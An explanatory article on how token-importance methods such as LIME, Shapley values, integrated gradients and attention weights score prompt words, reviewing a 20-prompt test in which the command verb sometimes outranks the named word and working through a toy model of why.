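# Why token-importance explanations of chat models highlight the wrong words

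## What a token-importance score measures

A token-importance score is a number that expresses how much one piece of a prompt mattered to a language model's answer. Researchers also call it an attribution or a saliency score, and they often show the scores as a map in which words with higher scores are shaded darker. *Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) tests scoring methods with the prompt "Say the word green". A chat model, a language model trained to reply to messages, should answer "green". In this prompt, "green" is the named word, the word the model is told to output, and "say" is the command verb, the verb that makes the prompt an instruction. Almost anyone would expect the darkest shading on "green", but suppose it falls on "say" instead.

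The high score for "say" looks wrong, but the cause is unclear. The method may have produced an inaccurate score. The model may really depend on "say", since without a verb the prompt is no longer clearly a request. Or the score may correctly measure something the reader did not want to know. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the score measures, and the common methods compute quite different things under the same name.

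### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or special markers. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter post on attribution, uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. Before a user's message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. The model therefore receives a message such as "Say the word green" with markers around it, and a score map may or may not display those markers.

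The model converts each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions. At the end, the model computes from the last position one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

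$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_t(x)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, including its template, $\ell_t(x)$ is the logit of the candidate token $t$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries, according to Mindful Modeler. After choosing a token, the system appends it to the text and runs the model again, so every later token depends on the prompt and the reply so far.

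A language model can be treated as a classifier with one class per token, so we have to choose a class before we can explain the model's output. Let $f(x)$ be the quantity we choose to explain, such as the log-probability of "green" as the first token of the reply.

### Six ways to compute a score

The simplest method deletes a token and looks at the result. The left-out effect of token $i$ is

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

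where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without that token. It is the drop in the output when one token disappears from an otherwise complete prompt. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) used it on neural networks that classify text, for instance by sentiment, and took the difference in the log-likelihood of the correct label after erasing a word; other papers call it occlusion, ablation or leave-one-out. It has a blind spot, which the tutorial for Captum, a software library of attribution methods, explains with an imagined case. A model predicts that a person plays golf if the person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. Dave is a lawyer in Palm Coast. Delete either fact and the other still suffices, so both get a left-out effect of zero.

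LIME deletes words in random combinations instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first draw how many words to keep, then draw the words, run the model on the shortened text, and repeat. Then they fit a linear model to the outputs, choosing coefficients $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

In this formula $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is in the shortened text $z$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for texts closer to the original. A word's score is its slope $w_i$ in the straight-line model that best fits all those outputs. For a four-word prompt, the samples include fragments such as "the green", and the model's outputs for these fragments affect the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that may have a nonzero $w_i$. They warn that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the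 original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. With $N$ as the set of $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ as the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, token $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when it is added to the prompt, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. In the golf case, whichever fact is added first produces the whole effect, and each fact comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output for the empty one. The effects of leaving out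 each token in turn may not add up to that difference. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that the sum is no longer guaranteed when the model draws its replies at random, unless the researcher stores one result for each shortened prompt and reuses it.

Exact Shapley values need $2^n$ shortened prompts, more than a million for twenty tokens, so in practice researchers sample. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for chat models, but its printed algorithm subtracts the average result without a token from the average result with it, which weights the subsets differently from the formula above. LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it uses one particular choice of weights and no cap on the coefficients, according to a theorem restated in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

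Gradient methods delete nothing. Gradient times input takes the embedding $e_i$ of a token and multiplies it by the slope of the output with respect to that embedding:

$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

The score estimates the token's contribution from the slope at the actual prompt, and it is exact only if the model is linear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how it can fail with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A model's output may be similarly flat when the model is already almost certain of "green".

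Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a reference input $e'$, which stands for the absence of the tokens, to the real input $e$:

$$(e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

A token's score is its share of the change in output as the whole prompt moves in a straight line from the reference to its real embeddings. On the plateau function, with 0 as the reference, this gives the correct answer of 1. The scores sum to $f(e) - f(e')$, and 20 to 300 evaluations are usually enough. But the points along the line are blends of embeddings, which may not correspond to any real words, according to *Week 7*, Bau Lab's course notes on attribution.

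Attention weights are numbers that the model computes anyway. When one position takes in information from the others, position $i$ gets the weight

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ is a vector for the receiving position, $k_i$ is a vector for position $i$, and $d$ is the length of both. The weight is the share that position $i$ has in the mixture. A model has many such mixtures in each layer, and one common recipe, which *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes, adds the weights up over all of them. The output $f$ appears nowhere in the formula. Someone who asks why the next token was "green" and someone who asks why it was not "blue" get the same map. The weights also omit how much the transferred information mattered afterwards, and they often pile up on the first token whatever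 that token means.

| Method | What a high score for "say" means | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out effect | Deleting "say" from the full prompt makes "green" less probable | Outputs |
| LIME | Among many shortened prompts, "green" tends to be more probable in those that keep "say" | Outputs |
| Shapley value | Adding "say" makes "green" more probable, on average over all orders | Outputs |
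| Gradient times input | The output rises steeply as the embedding of "say" grows | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | "Say" accounts for much of the change as the prompt moves away from the reference | Gradients |
| Attention weights | Later positions take in a lot from the position of "say" | Attention weights |

The last column matters because companies that sell access to a model through an API, a service that accepts text and returns text, do not provide gradients or attention weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) makes this point about proprietary models generally. Deletion methods still work through an API, but sometimes only crudely, because some services return no log-probabilities and others return them only for the few most likely tokens, as Mindful Modeler notes. A researcher may then be able to record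 only whether the reply was "green", and could miss a fall in its probability from 99 to 60 per cent.

### Four choices behind every score

A token's importance score depends on which output is scored as well as on the method, and that output need not be a single log-probability. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate scores for one logit, for the full distribution over next tokens and for the model's uncertainty. These scores can differ for the same word. If deleting a word leaves "green" at 90 per cent but moves the other 10 per cent from one alternative to another, the word has a score of zero for "green" but a nonzero score for the whole distribution.

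When a reply has several tokens, each has its own set of scores, so eight prompt tokens and six reply tokens produce 48 scores. If a model answers "Sure! Green", a map for the first token explains "Sure" rather than "Green". Horovicz and Goldshmidt avoid this problem by scoring each reply to a partial prompt as a whole, based on how similar its words are to those of the reply to the full prompt. For one-word replies, this measure is close to all or nothing.

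A token-importance score also depends on the reference input, which the actual input is compared against. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observe that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we say what the input should have been instead. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients credit each input with half of the output. With (1, 0) as the reference, they credit the second input with all of it and the first with none. Both results are correct, and the even split will matter later for the command verb and the named word.

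For text, "absent" can mean a deleted word, a placeholder, an end-of-text marker or a vector of zeros. Deleting "say" leaves "the word green", a fragment that few users would send, and the model's response may reflect that oddness. Captum lets users put in a natural substitute, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". This keeps the sentence normal, but the score then compares Palm Coast with Seattle rather than with no city. Even an empty prompt is not neutral, because a chat model will still reply to it. Naudot and colleagues use that reply as their starting point.

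Readers of a finished map rarely notice how the prompt was cut into pieces. Tokens can be too small to mean anything. In the Captum tutorial, for example, "Palm" breaks into "Pal" and "m". Gohari Sadr and colleagues cut at spaces, so "step-by-step" counts as one word. A piece can also span several words, such as a city and its state, which are then removed or kept together. The chat template raises the same issue. In one of Captum's examples, the code adds the instruction markers to every altered prompt. Because the markers are always present, they never receive a score, and the map cannot show whether they mattered.

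Finally, a score may explain why the model said "green" or why it said "green" rather than something else. That something else is the foil, and with a foil the scored quantity becomes a difference:

$$f(x) = \log p(\text{green} \mid x) - \log p(\text{foil} \mid x)$$

"Say" should score much lower when the foil is "blue", because the verb fits "Say the word blue" just as well. But the verb may be what separates the named word from a foil such as "What", which could begin a reply asking what the user meant. Gohari Sadr and colleagues set up LIME as a choice between the named word and any other output, which combines both kinds of alternative. A reader who sees "say" ranked highest and thinks of "blue" has a narrower contrast in mind than the one the method used.

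### Influence, faithfulness and plausibility

It helps to have something firmer than a score to compare the score with. The causal influence of a token is the change in the output that a stated intervention on the token produces, where an intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal state. For replacing token $i$ with $r$, it is

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow r})$$

A token's influence is defined only relative to a stated intervention. For example, replacing "say" with "print" may barely change the reply, while replacing it with "translate" may change the reply completely.

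By this definition, the left-out effect is the causal influence of deletion from the full prompt. The Shapley value is an average of many influences, most of them measured on fragments of the prompt. Gradient times input extrapolates from a tiny change to an embedding, which no typed text could produce, and an attention weight involves no intervention on the prompt at all. Sarpong and Commey are stricter and hold that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that papers seldom state. Janzing and colleagues' counterargument suits chat models well. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, and an experimenter can set those inputs at will.

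They also show how a score can fail to measure an input's causal effect. Suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs in the data are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. When both are 1, a method that infers a missing first input from the second gives the second a Shapley value of ¼, although changing it would never change the output. A method that fills in the missing value independently of the other input gives the second input the correct score of zero. Some text methods run a similar risk because they replace a missing word with one that another language model predicts from the surrounding words.

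An attribution is faithful to the extent that it predicts how interventions change the output. This definition is narrower than the usual one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process and plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and notes that an explanation can have either without the other. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers use proxies, whose results can differ, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Huang and Chan (2026) describe the standard proxies in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Researchers either remove the high-scoring tokens and see whether the output changes a lot, or keep only those tokens and see whether it stays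 the same. Bau Lab recommends a more specific check. If "France" scores high in "The capital of France is", researchers can change it to "Italy" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical evaluation they could think of separated a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of the altered input. Still, changing the input is a better test of a map than looking at it. Suppose someone deletes "say" and the model, given "the word green", begins to explain what the word means. The map that peaked on "say" was then right about the effect of deletion, even if it looked odd. A map with all its weight on "green" and none on "say" would have been wrong, though it would have looked right to nearly every reader.

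## Twenty prompts that tell the model which word to say

One way to test an importance score is to use prompts where people can agree beforehand which word matters most. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tried to write 20 such prompts, each telling the model to output one named word, number or letter. Examples are "Say the word green", "Print the digits 123", "Say red and then stop" and "Carefully type silver when responding here". The researchers reasoned that "green" must matter most in the first prompt because a model that does not answer "green" has failed it. A scoring method passes if it gives the named word the highest score.

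These prompts were a preliminary check. The main study was about stock instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step", which people add to a problem because models then tend to answer better. Nobody knows in advance which word of such an instruction improves the answers, so each method first has to be tested on prompts where the important word is known. Horovicz and Goldshmidt had run the opposite check in 2024, inserting random words into prompts and looking at whether each method gave those words low scores.

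### How LIME and ZIP score the same prompt

The test covered four chat models: GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Llama 2 from Meta, and Mixtral from Mistral AI. For LIME, the researchers used 50 shortened versions of each prompt and recorded only whether the reply was the named word. A four-word prompt has 16 versions, counting the full and the empty one, so the 50 draws include many repeats. The longest prompt has nine words and 512 versions, most of which LIME never tried.

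The other method was their own, a score called ZIP. It also deletes words, but it mostly replaces them. To score "breath" in the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", ZIP first has a language model write ten versions with a synonym in place of "breath", then ten with a co-hyponym (another member of the same category, as "blue" is for "green"). A language model then checks, answering yes or no, whether each new sentence is meaningful and grammatical. One more version leaves "breath" out.

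The researchers then attach each version to the same set of problems and compare the answers with those to the original instruction. The disagreement $d$ is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it stays the same. The word's score is the average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{ZIP}_i = \frac{100}{|P_i|\,m} \sum_{p \in P_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m} d_{pj}$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of altered instructions for word $i$, and $m$ is the number of problems, which was 150 in each dataset. If all 20 substitutes for "breath" pass the check, there are 21 altered instructions and 3,150 answers to compare. "Breath" scored 37.52 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on AQUA-RAT, a collection of multiple-choice algebra problems. With 21 altered instructions, that score would mean about 1,180 of the 3,150 answers changed.

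The 20 test prompts have no problem attached, so $d$ is 1 whenever the reply is anything other than the named word. This rule helps ZIP a great deal. If ZIP replaces "green" with "blue", an obedient model answers "Blue", which counts as a disagreement. Every other substitute for "green" also produces a disagreement, so the word scores 100. If ZIP replaces "say" with a synonym, the model still answers "Green". If only deleting "say" changes the reply, the verb has one disagreement in 21 and scores below 5. LIME uses only fragments of the prompt, not sentences with substitutes, and in a fragment the verb may be as necessary as the named word.

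### Which word came first

ZIP did much better in every model.

| Model | LIME | ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 100% |
| Mixtral | 80% | 95% |
| Llama 2 | 55% | 90% |

In 80 trials (20 prompts in each of four models), LIME ranked the named word first 50 times and ZIP 75 times. ZIP alone succeeded in 27 trials, and LIME alone in two.

LIME handled "Say the word green" correctly in all four models. It also never failed on "Type purple in your response now", "Begin by writing hello and then finish" or "Type the letter X". No prompt defeated it in all four models, and where it failed, the word at the top was often a different one in each. These are its top-ranked words for some of the prompts that went wrong:

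| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print the digits 123 | print | 123 | digits | digits |
| Display the word circle | circle | word | circle | display |
| Repeat the term mirror | repeat | mirror and repeat, tied | term | mirror |
| When you respond lead with river | river | lead | respond | river |
| Answer with the word pizza | with | with | pizza | pizza |
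| Enter the word tomato | the | the | tomato | tomato |
| Nine is the number you should write | nine | nine | nine | should |
| Can you mention the direction up in our chat? | chat | up | chat | direction |

Some of these are hard to take seriously as explanations. Few people would say that GPT-4o mini answered "tomato" because of the word "the". "Print" and "digits" are easier to defend, since both say something about what the user wants. A count from the published results for all four models puts LIME's 30 errors into four groups:

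| Word that LIME ranked first | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral | Llama 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category noun, such as "number" or "value" | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Verb, such as "say" or "print" | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Function word: "the", "with", "no", "should" | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Reference to the setting: "chat", "here" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All errors | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 30 |

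Eight of the nine verbs are command verbs. The exception is "respond" in "When you respond lead with river", where the command is "lead". The word "no", which ranked first for Llama 2 in "Print carrot with no additional text", could also be put in another category because it belongs to an instruction about the reply's format.

Category nouns are the largest group even though only 13 of the 20 prompts contain one. LIME failed in 23 of the 52 trials (44 per cent) on those prompts and in 7 of the 28 trials (25 per cent) on the rest, so the extra noun may make LIME more likely to fail. But the two sets of prompts differ in other ways, and LIME never failed on "Say the word green", which contains a category noun.

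The prompt about "up" is the only one that ZIP also often got wrong. ZIP ranked "up" first only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It ranked "direction" first for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral, and "chat" first for Llama 2. These are three of ZIP's five errors. The prompt is also the only one phrased as a question, and it is ambiguous. "Up in our chat" can mean earlier in the conversation, in which case the user wants to hear again about a direction that somebody has already mentioned. If this ambiguity affects a model's answer, "direction" and "chat" are reasonable words for the answer to depend on, and the fault lies with the prompt. We can't tell from the results which reading the models followed.

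### Was "repeat" a mistake?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues treat every top word other than the named one as an error. Their argument is that, in "Print the digits 123", only changes to "123" should affect whether the model outputs "123". They also printed some of GPT-4o mini's replies to altered prompts, and several of these replies contradict that argument. An ellipsis marks a missing word:

| Prompt | Reply |
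|---|---|
| Repeat the term mirror | Mirror |
| … the term mirror | Reflection |
| Recite the term mirror | Mirror |
| Repeat the term glass | Glass |
| Print the digits 123 | 123 |
| … the digits 123 | One |
| Display the digits 123 | 123 |
| Print the digits … | 1234567890 |

Without "repeat", the model no longer treats "the term mirror" as a request to output the word, and its reply looks more like word association. The prompt still contains "mirror", but the model does not output it. A left-out effect measured on whether the reply is "Mirror" would therefore be as large for "repeat" as it could be for any word, including "mirror" itself.

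"Repeat" and "print" are the words that LIME ranked first for GPT-4o mini in these two prompts. The model does depend on them, as the ranking implies, at least when the alternative is a prompt with no verb. But the replies do not justify a higher score for "repeat" than for "mirror", since the model depends on both. A tie would describe the situation better, and LIME gave the two words the same score for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers counted that tie as a success and the nearly identical result for GPT-4o mini as a failure.

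The replacements in the table lead to a different ranking. Changing "repeat" to "recite" leaves the answer the same, while changing "mirror" to "glass" gives "Glass". So deleting the verb has a large effect, but replacing it with a similar verb has almost none. Most readers probably want to know the effect of replacing a word, and the test marks LIME wrong for measuring the effect of deleting it. ZIP's lead over LIME therefore largely measures how well each method's changes to the prompt match the readers' question.

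This defence works better for the command verbs than for the other words. For function words, the printed replies are evidence against it. GPT-4o mini still answers "Mirror" to "Repeat term mirror" and "Circle" to "Display word circle", so deleting "the" did no harm in either prompt. "Enter the word tomato" is so similar that LIME's choice of "the" looks like a mistake. There are no printed deletions for "with" in "Answer with the word pizza" or for Llama 2's "should". "Should" may matter more, because removing it turns "Nine is the number you should write" into a statement, "Nine is the number you write".

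The evidence on category nouns is mixed. GPT-4o mini still answers "Green" when "word" is deleted from "Say the word green". But it answers "O" to "Display the letter circle", so changing the category noun can override the named word. LIME ranked "number" first in three of the four models for "Write the number seven", possibly because "number" affects whether a model writes "seven" or "7" and the test requires the exact word. None of the printed examples tests this explanation.

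*LIME-LLM* (2026) probes models with "fluent counterfactuals, not broken text", according to its subtitle. Here, using only fluent replacements would hide the fact that GPT-4o mini does not output "mirror" unless something in the prompt requests it.

### Ties, chance and older models

With only 20 prompts, each counts for five percentage points, so LIME's scores of 60 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ by one prompt. The gap between the two methods is too large to dismiss in this way. But the 80 trials reuse the same 20 sentences, several of which are nearly alike, and other sentences could give different percentages.

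The test also scores only the top word, so a map fails whether "mirror" comes a close second to "repeat" or has no weight. The lists of top words therefore don't show whether the seven function-word errors were near misses or large errors.

A tie counts as a success if the named word shares the top score. ZIP had five ties and LIME had one. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, ZIP scored "word" as high as "pizza" in one prompt and as high as "tomato" in another. In Llama 2, it gave "print", "digits" and "123" the same score, which is very little help in identifying the word the model relied on. If ties counted as failures, ZIP would fall from 100 to 85 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and would no longer have a perfect score in any model. Over all four models, ZIP would fall from 75 successes to 70 and LIME from 50 to 49, so ZIP would still be well ahead.

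The models' replies are also partly random. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to 0.5. The software divides the logits by this number before it applies softmax, so at 0.5 likely tokens become likelier without becoming certain. If a fragment gives "green" a 60 per cent probability and another word 40 per cent before this division, the model answers "green" about 69 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The same fragment can then count as a success in one of LIME's 50 samples and as a failure in the next. When two words have nearly equal coefficients, a few such chance results decide which one ranks first. This could explain some of the disagreement between models, and a second run on the same model would show how much.

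It is also unclear which foil LIME used. The set-up description allows any other output as the foil, but the caption to the published LIME maps mentions only the second most probable output.

Finally, all four models are old. The newest, GPT-4o mini, dates from July 2024. A newer model might interpret "the term mirror" as a garbled request and answer "Mirror", which would lower the verb's score without any change to LIME. It might also reply with a clarifying question, which would keep the score high.

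### When nobody knows the right word

After checking ZIP on the 20 prompts, Gohari Sadr and colleagues used it on seven stock instructions for reasoning and translation. Again, the top-ranked word was sometimes one that few readers would pick. "Let's" ranked first in four of the 19 combinations of instruction and dataset for both Llama 2 and Mixtral. "Please" ranked first twice for Llama 2 and once for Mixtral, each time in translation from Chinese. "Let's" ranked first once for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and neither word ever ranked first for GPT-4o mini. When 15 people marked the words they thought most important in "Let's think step-by-step", they gave "Let's" little weight.

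These instructions don't specify a word, so nobody can say that "Let's" is the wrong answer. But some of the margins are tiny. For Mixtral on the Big Bench reasoning problems, "Let's" scored 58.60 and "step-by-step" scored 58.50.

The overall level of the scores is also suspicious. With "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4o mini's top word scored 28.44 on AQUA-RAT, 5.83 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 3.80 on Big Bench. The model's error rates on the three datasets were 31.74, 8.41 and 3.07 per cent, so the scores closely track the error rates. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that the wording of an instruction matters more on harder problems. But a model that is unsure of its answer may also answer differently when given the same prompt again, and ZIP would attribute that change to whichever word the researchers had altered. Running the unaltered instruction twice would give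 a baseline to subtract.

A high ZIP score also does not mean that a word helps. For GPT-4o mini on AQUA-RAT, "step-by-step" scored highest in the instruction about taking a deep breath. In one published example, the model calculated the price of some fruit as 168 rupees with the full instruction, but got the correct total of 336 after the researchers removed "step-by-step".

No one appears to have repeated the named-word test on newer models. The closest later work, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026), scored seven prompts in eight small models, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, but none of the prompts tells the model which word to say. The score compares the probability of the reply given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. The second probability is an average over every token in the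 vocabulary that could stand in that position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. This avoids broken text, because implausible substitutes have almost no weight.

High scores still went to words that a reader would skip. In one prompt, a water bottle does not fit into a bag because "it" was too big, and the model has to say what "it" refers to. The labels "Sentence" and "Question", which only mark the two parts of the prompt, scored high in most of the models shown.

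Shilpika and colleagues then changed one such label. In a prompt about the launch of the Cassini space probe, the text had the label "Passage", and part of that word received a negative score in Llama 3.2, which means that other tokens in the same place would have made the model's reply more probable. The muddled reply began with "1997?" and continued with a remark about declarative sentences. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model began with "The answer is 1997." It gave the same reply when they replaced only the second half of the word, making the label "Passentence".

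## Why the command verb scores as high as the named word

GPT-4o mini answered "Reflection" to "the term mirror", so it needed "repeat" as well as "mirror" to give the right reply. A toy model shows what this double dependence does to importance scores. It reads "Say the word green", ignores "the" and "word", and answers "green" only if the prompt contains both "say" and "green". Let $v$ be 1 if the verb is present and 0 if it is missing, and let $k$ be the same for the named word. The toy model's output is then

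$$f = v \times k$$

The model outputs 1 for the full prompt and 0 if either word is missing. We know exactly how it works, so a strange score can't be due to a hidden quirk in the model.

### Five methods, five ties

Deleting "say" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its left-out effect is 1. Deleting "green" does the same. Because either deletion alone removes the whole answer, the two effects add up to 2, even though the output never exceeds 1.

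The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which "say" and "green" can be added. In either order, the first word leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each word scores ½.

LIME fits a straight line to the outputs for all four combinations, which are 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four count equally, the best line is

$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 k$$

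This line predicts ¾ for the full prompt, ¼ for either word alone and −¼ for neither. Each prediction is off by ¼ because a straight line can't represent an effect that requires both words.

The gradient methods need $v$ and $k$ to take values between 0 and 1, which scale the embeddings of "say" and "green". The slope of $f$ with respect to $v$ is $k$, which is 1 at the full prompt, so gradient times input gives "say" a score of 1, and "green" gets the same. Integrated gradients increases $v$ and $k$ together from 0 to 1 and averages the slopes along the way. When both equal $\alpha$, each slope is $\alpha$, so each word scores ½, the average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

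| Method | "say" | "green" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out effect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| LIME, no distance weights | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The ties are correct because swapping $v$ and $k$ leaves $f$ unchanged. A method that scored one word higher would show a difference that doesn't exist. Scoring the pair would be more informative, for example with the interaction $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which is 1 here and would be 0 if the two words contributed independently. One limitation Gohari Sadr and colleagues list for their own ZIP score is that it tests words one at a time and misses their joint effects.

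### What decides the top rank

When two words matter equally, chance can decide which one ranks first. Suppose LIME draws 50 random versions of the two-word prompt "say green". Both words appear in 13 versions, neither in 13, "say" alone in 10 and "green" alone in 14. The toy model answers "green" only in the 13 versions that have both words. The fitted line gives "say" 0.54 and "green" 0.46, only because "green" happened to appear in more of the versions where the model didn't answer "green".

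Longer prompts give LIME even less evidence. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the standard software is equally likely to delete any number of words, from one to all of them. In a four-word prompt, "say" and "green" both remain in only one sample in six, or about eight out of 50. The software takes 5,000 samples by default, a hundred times as many as LIME had in the test with 20 prompts.

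In real models the tie is rarely exact. For a two-word prompt, the left-out effect, the Shapley value and LIME all put the same distance between the two words:

$$\text{score of "say"} - \text{score of "green"} = f(1,0) - f(0,1)$$

The verb scores higher than the named word only if "say" alone produces the answer "green" more often than "green" alone does, which should be rare. If a model answers "green" to the bare word "green" 20 per cent of the time and never to the bare word "say", the Shapley values are 0.6 for the named word and 0.4 for the verb. This fits the results from the 20 prompts, where LIME ranked the named word first in 50 trials and a command verb first in only eight. Because the answer depends on both words, the verb scores close to the named word, and chance may then put it first.

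Measuring importance in log-probabilities makes it easier for the verb to outscore the named word. Suppose the full prompt gives "green" a probability of 0.9. Given only the word "green", the model starts describing the colour, and the probability that its reply begins with "green" is 1 in 10,000. Given only "say", the model is at least prepared to utter a single word, and the probability is 1 in 1,000. Neither word alone would produce the answer in practice. But removing "say" from the full prompt lowers the log-probability of the answer by 9.1, while removing "green" lowers it by 6.8, so the verb scores higher because of a side effect of grammar.

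### Replacing a word instead of deleting it

The command verb and the named word get the same score when each is deleted, but different scores when each is replaced with other words. This is because many verbs in the toy model, such as "print" and "write", set $v$ to 1, but only one word sets $k$ to 1.

The score of Shilpika and colleagues averages over the tokens that could have stood in a position. For a reply $r$ and a prompt $x$, token $i$ scores

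$$A_i = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_t B(t)\, p(r \mid x_{i \leftarrow t})}$$

where $B(t)$ is the probability of finding token $t$ in position $i$, given the rest of the prompt. Language models only predict forwards, so they don't supply $B(t)$ directly. Shilpika and colleagues get it from Bayes' rule: they multiply the probability of $t$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens after $t$, then scale the results so that they sum to one.

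For example, suppose that "say", "print", "write" and similar verbs have 80 per cent of the weight in the first position, and that the model answers "green" with a probability of 0.95 after any of them. Verbs such as "translate" have the other 20 per cent, and the probability after them is 0.05. The average probability is 0.77, so "say" scores $\ln(0.95/0.77)$, or 0.21. Thousands of words fit in the last position. If "green" has 1 per cent of the weight there and no other word leads to the reply "green", the average is 0.0095 and "green" scores $\ln(0.95/0.0095)$, or 4.6.

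Shilpika and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts the effects of actual replacements. They swapped each prompt token for its likeliest substitutes, enough to cover 90 per cent of the probability, and counted how often the reply stayed the same. Replacing a token with a higher score left the reply unchanged less often. The method takes a lot of computation because it sums over the whole vocabulary for every token in the prompt. They suggest keeping only the most probable substitutes in future versions.

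A low score here is ambiguous, though. "Say" scores low because its likely substitutes have the same effect. But a token also scores near zero if the rest of the prompt makes it easy to guess. In "Answer with the word pizza", hardly anything except "with" fits between "answer" and "the". Its score would be close to zero even if removing it would change the response a lot, since almost all the prompts being averaged contain "with". Finding out whether a word can safely be left out still requires deleting it.

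### Why "green" rather than "blue"

A foil can break the tie without changing how we alter the prompt. Here are more invented probabilities for the first word of the reply. "The" stands for a reply that starts to describe the colour or explain the word:

| Prompt | "green" | "blue" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say the word green | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| the word green | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0.8 |
| Say the word | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

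Without a foil, the command verb and the named word get the same score. Deleting either one divides the probability of "green" by 300, so each has a left-out effect of $\ln 300$, or 5.7, on the log-probability of "green".

With "blue" as the foil, the score is $\ln p(\text{green}) - \ln p(\text{blue})$, which is 5.7 for the full prompt. Deleting "say" divides both probabilities by 300, so the difference stays at 5.7 and the verb scores zero. Deleting "green" makes the two colours equally likely, so the difference falls to zero and the named word scores 5.7. With "The" as the foil, "say" scores higher than "green" (10.1 against 7.3) because the verb stops the model from talking about the word instead of saying it.

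The verb's score of zero depends on the assumption that both colours fall by the same factor. A real model that starts to describe green might well mention blue, and the verb would then keep some of its score.

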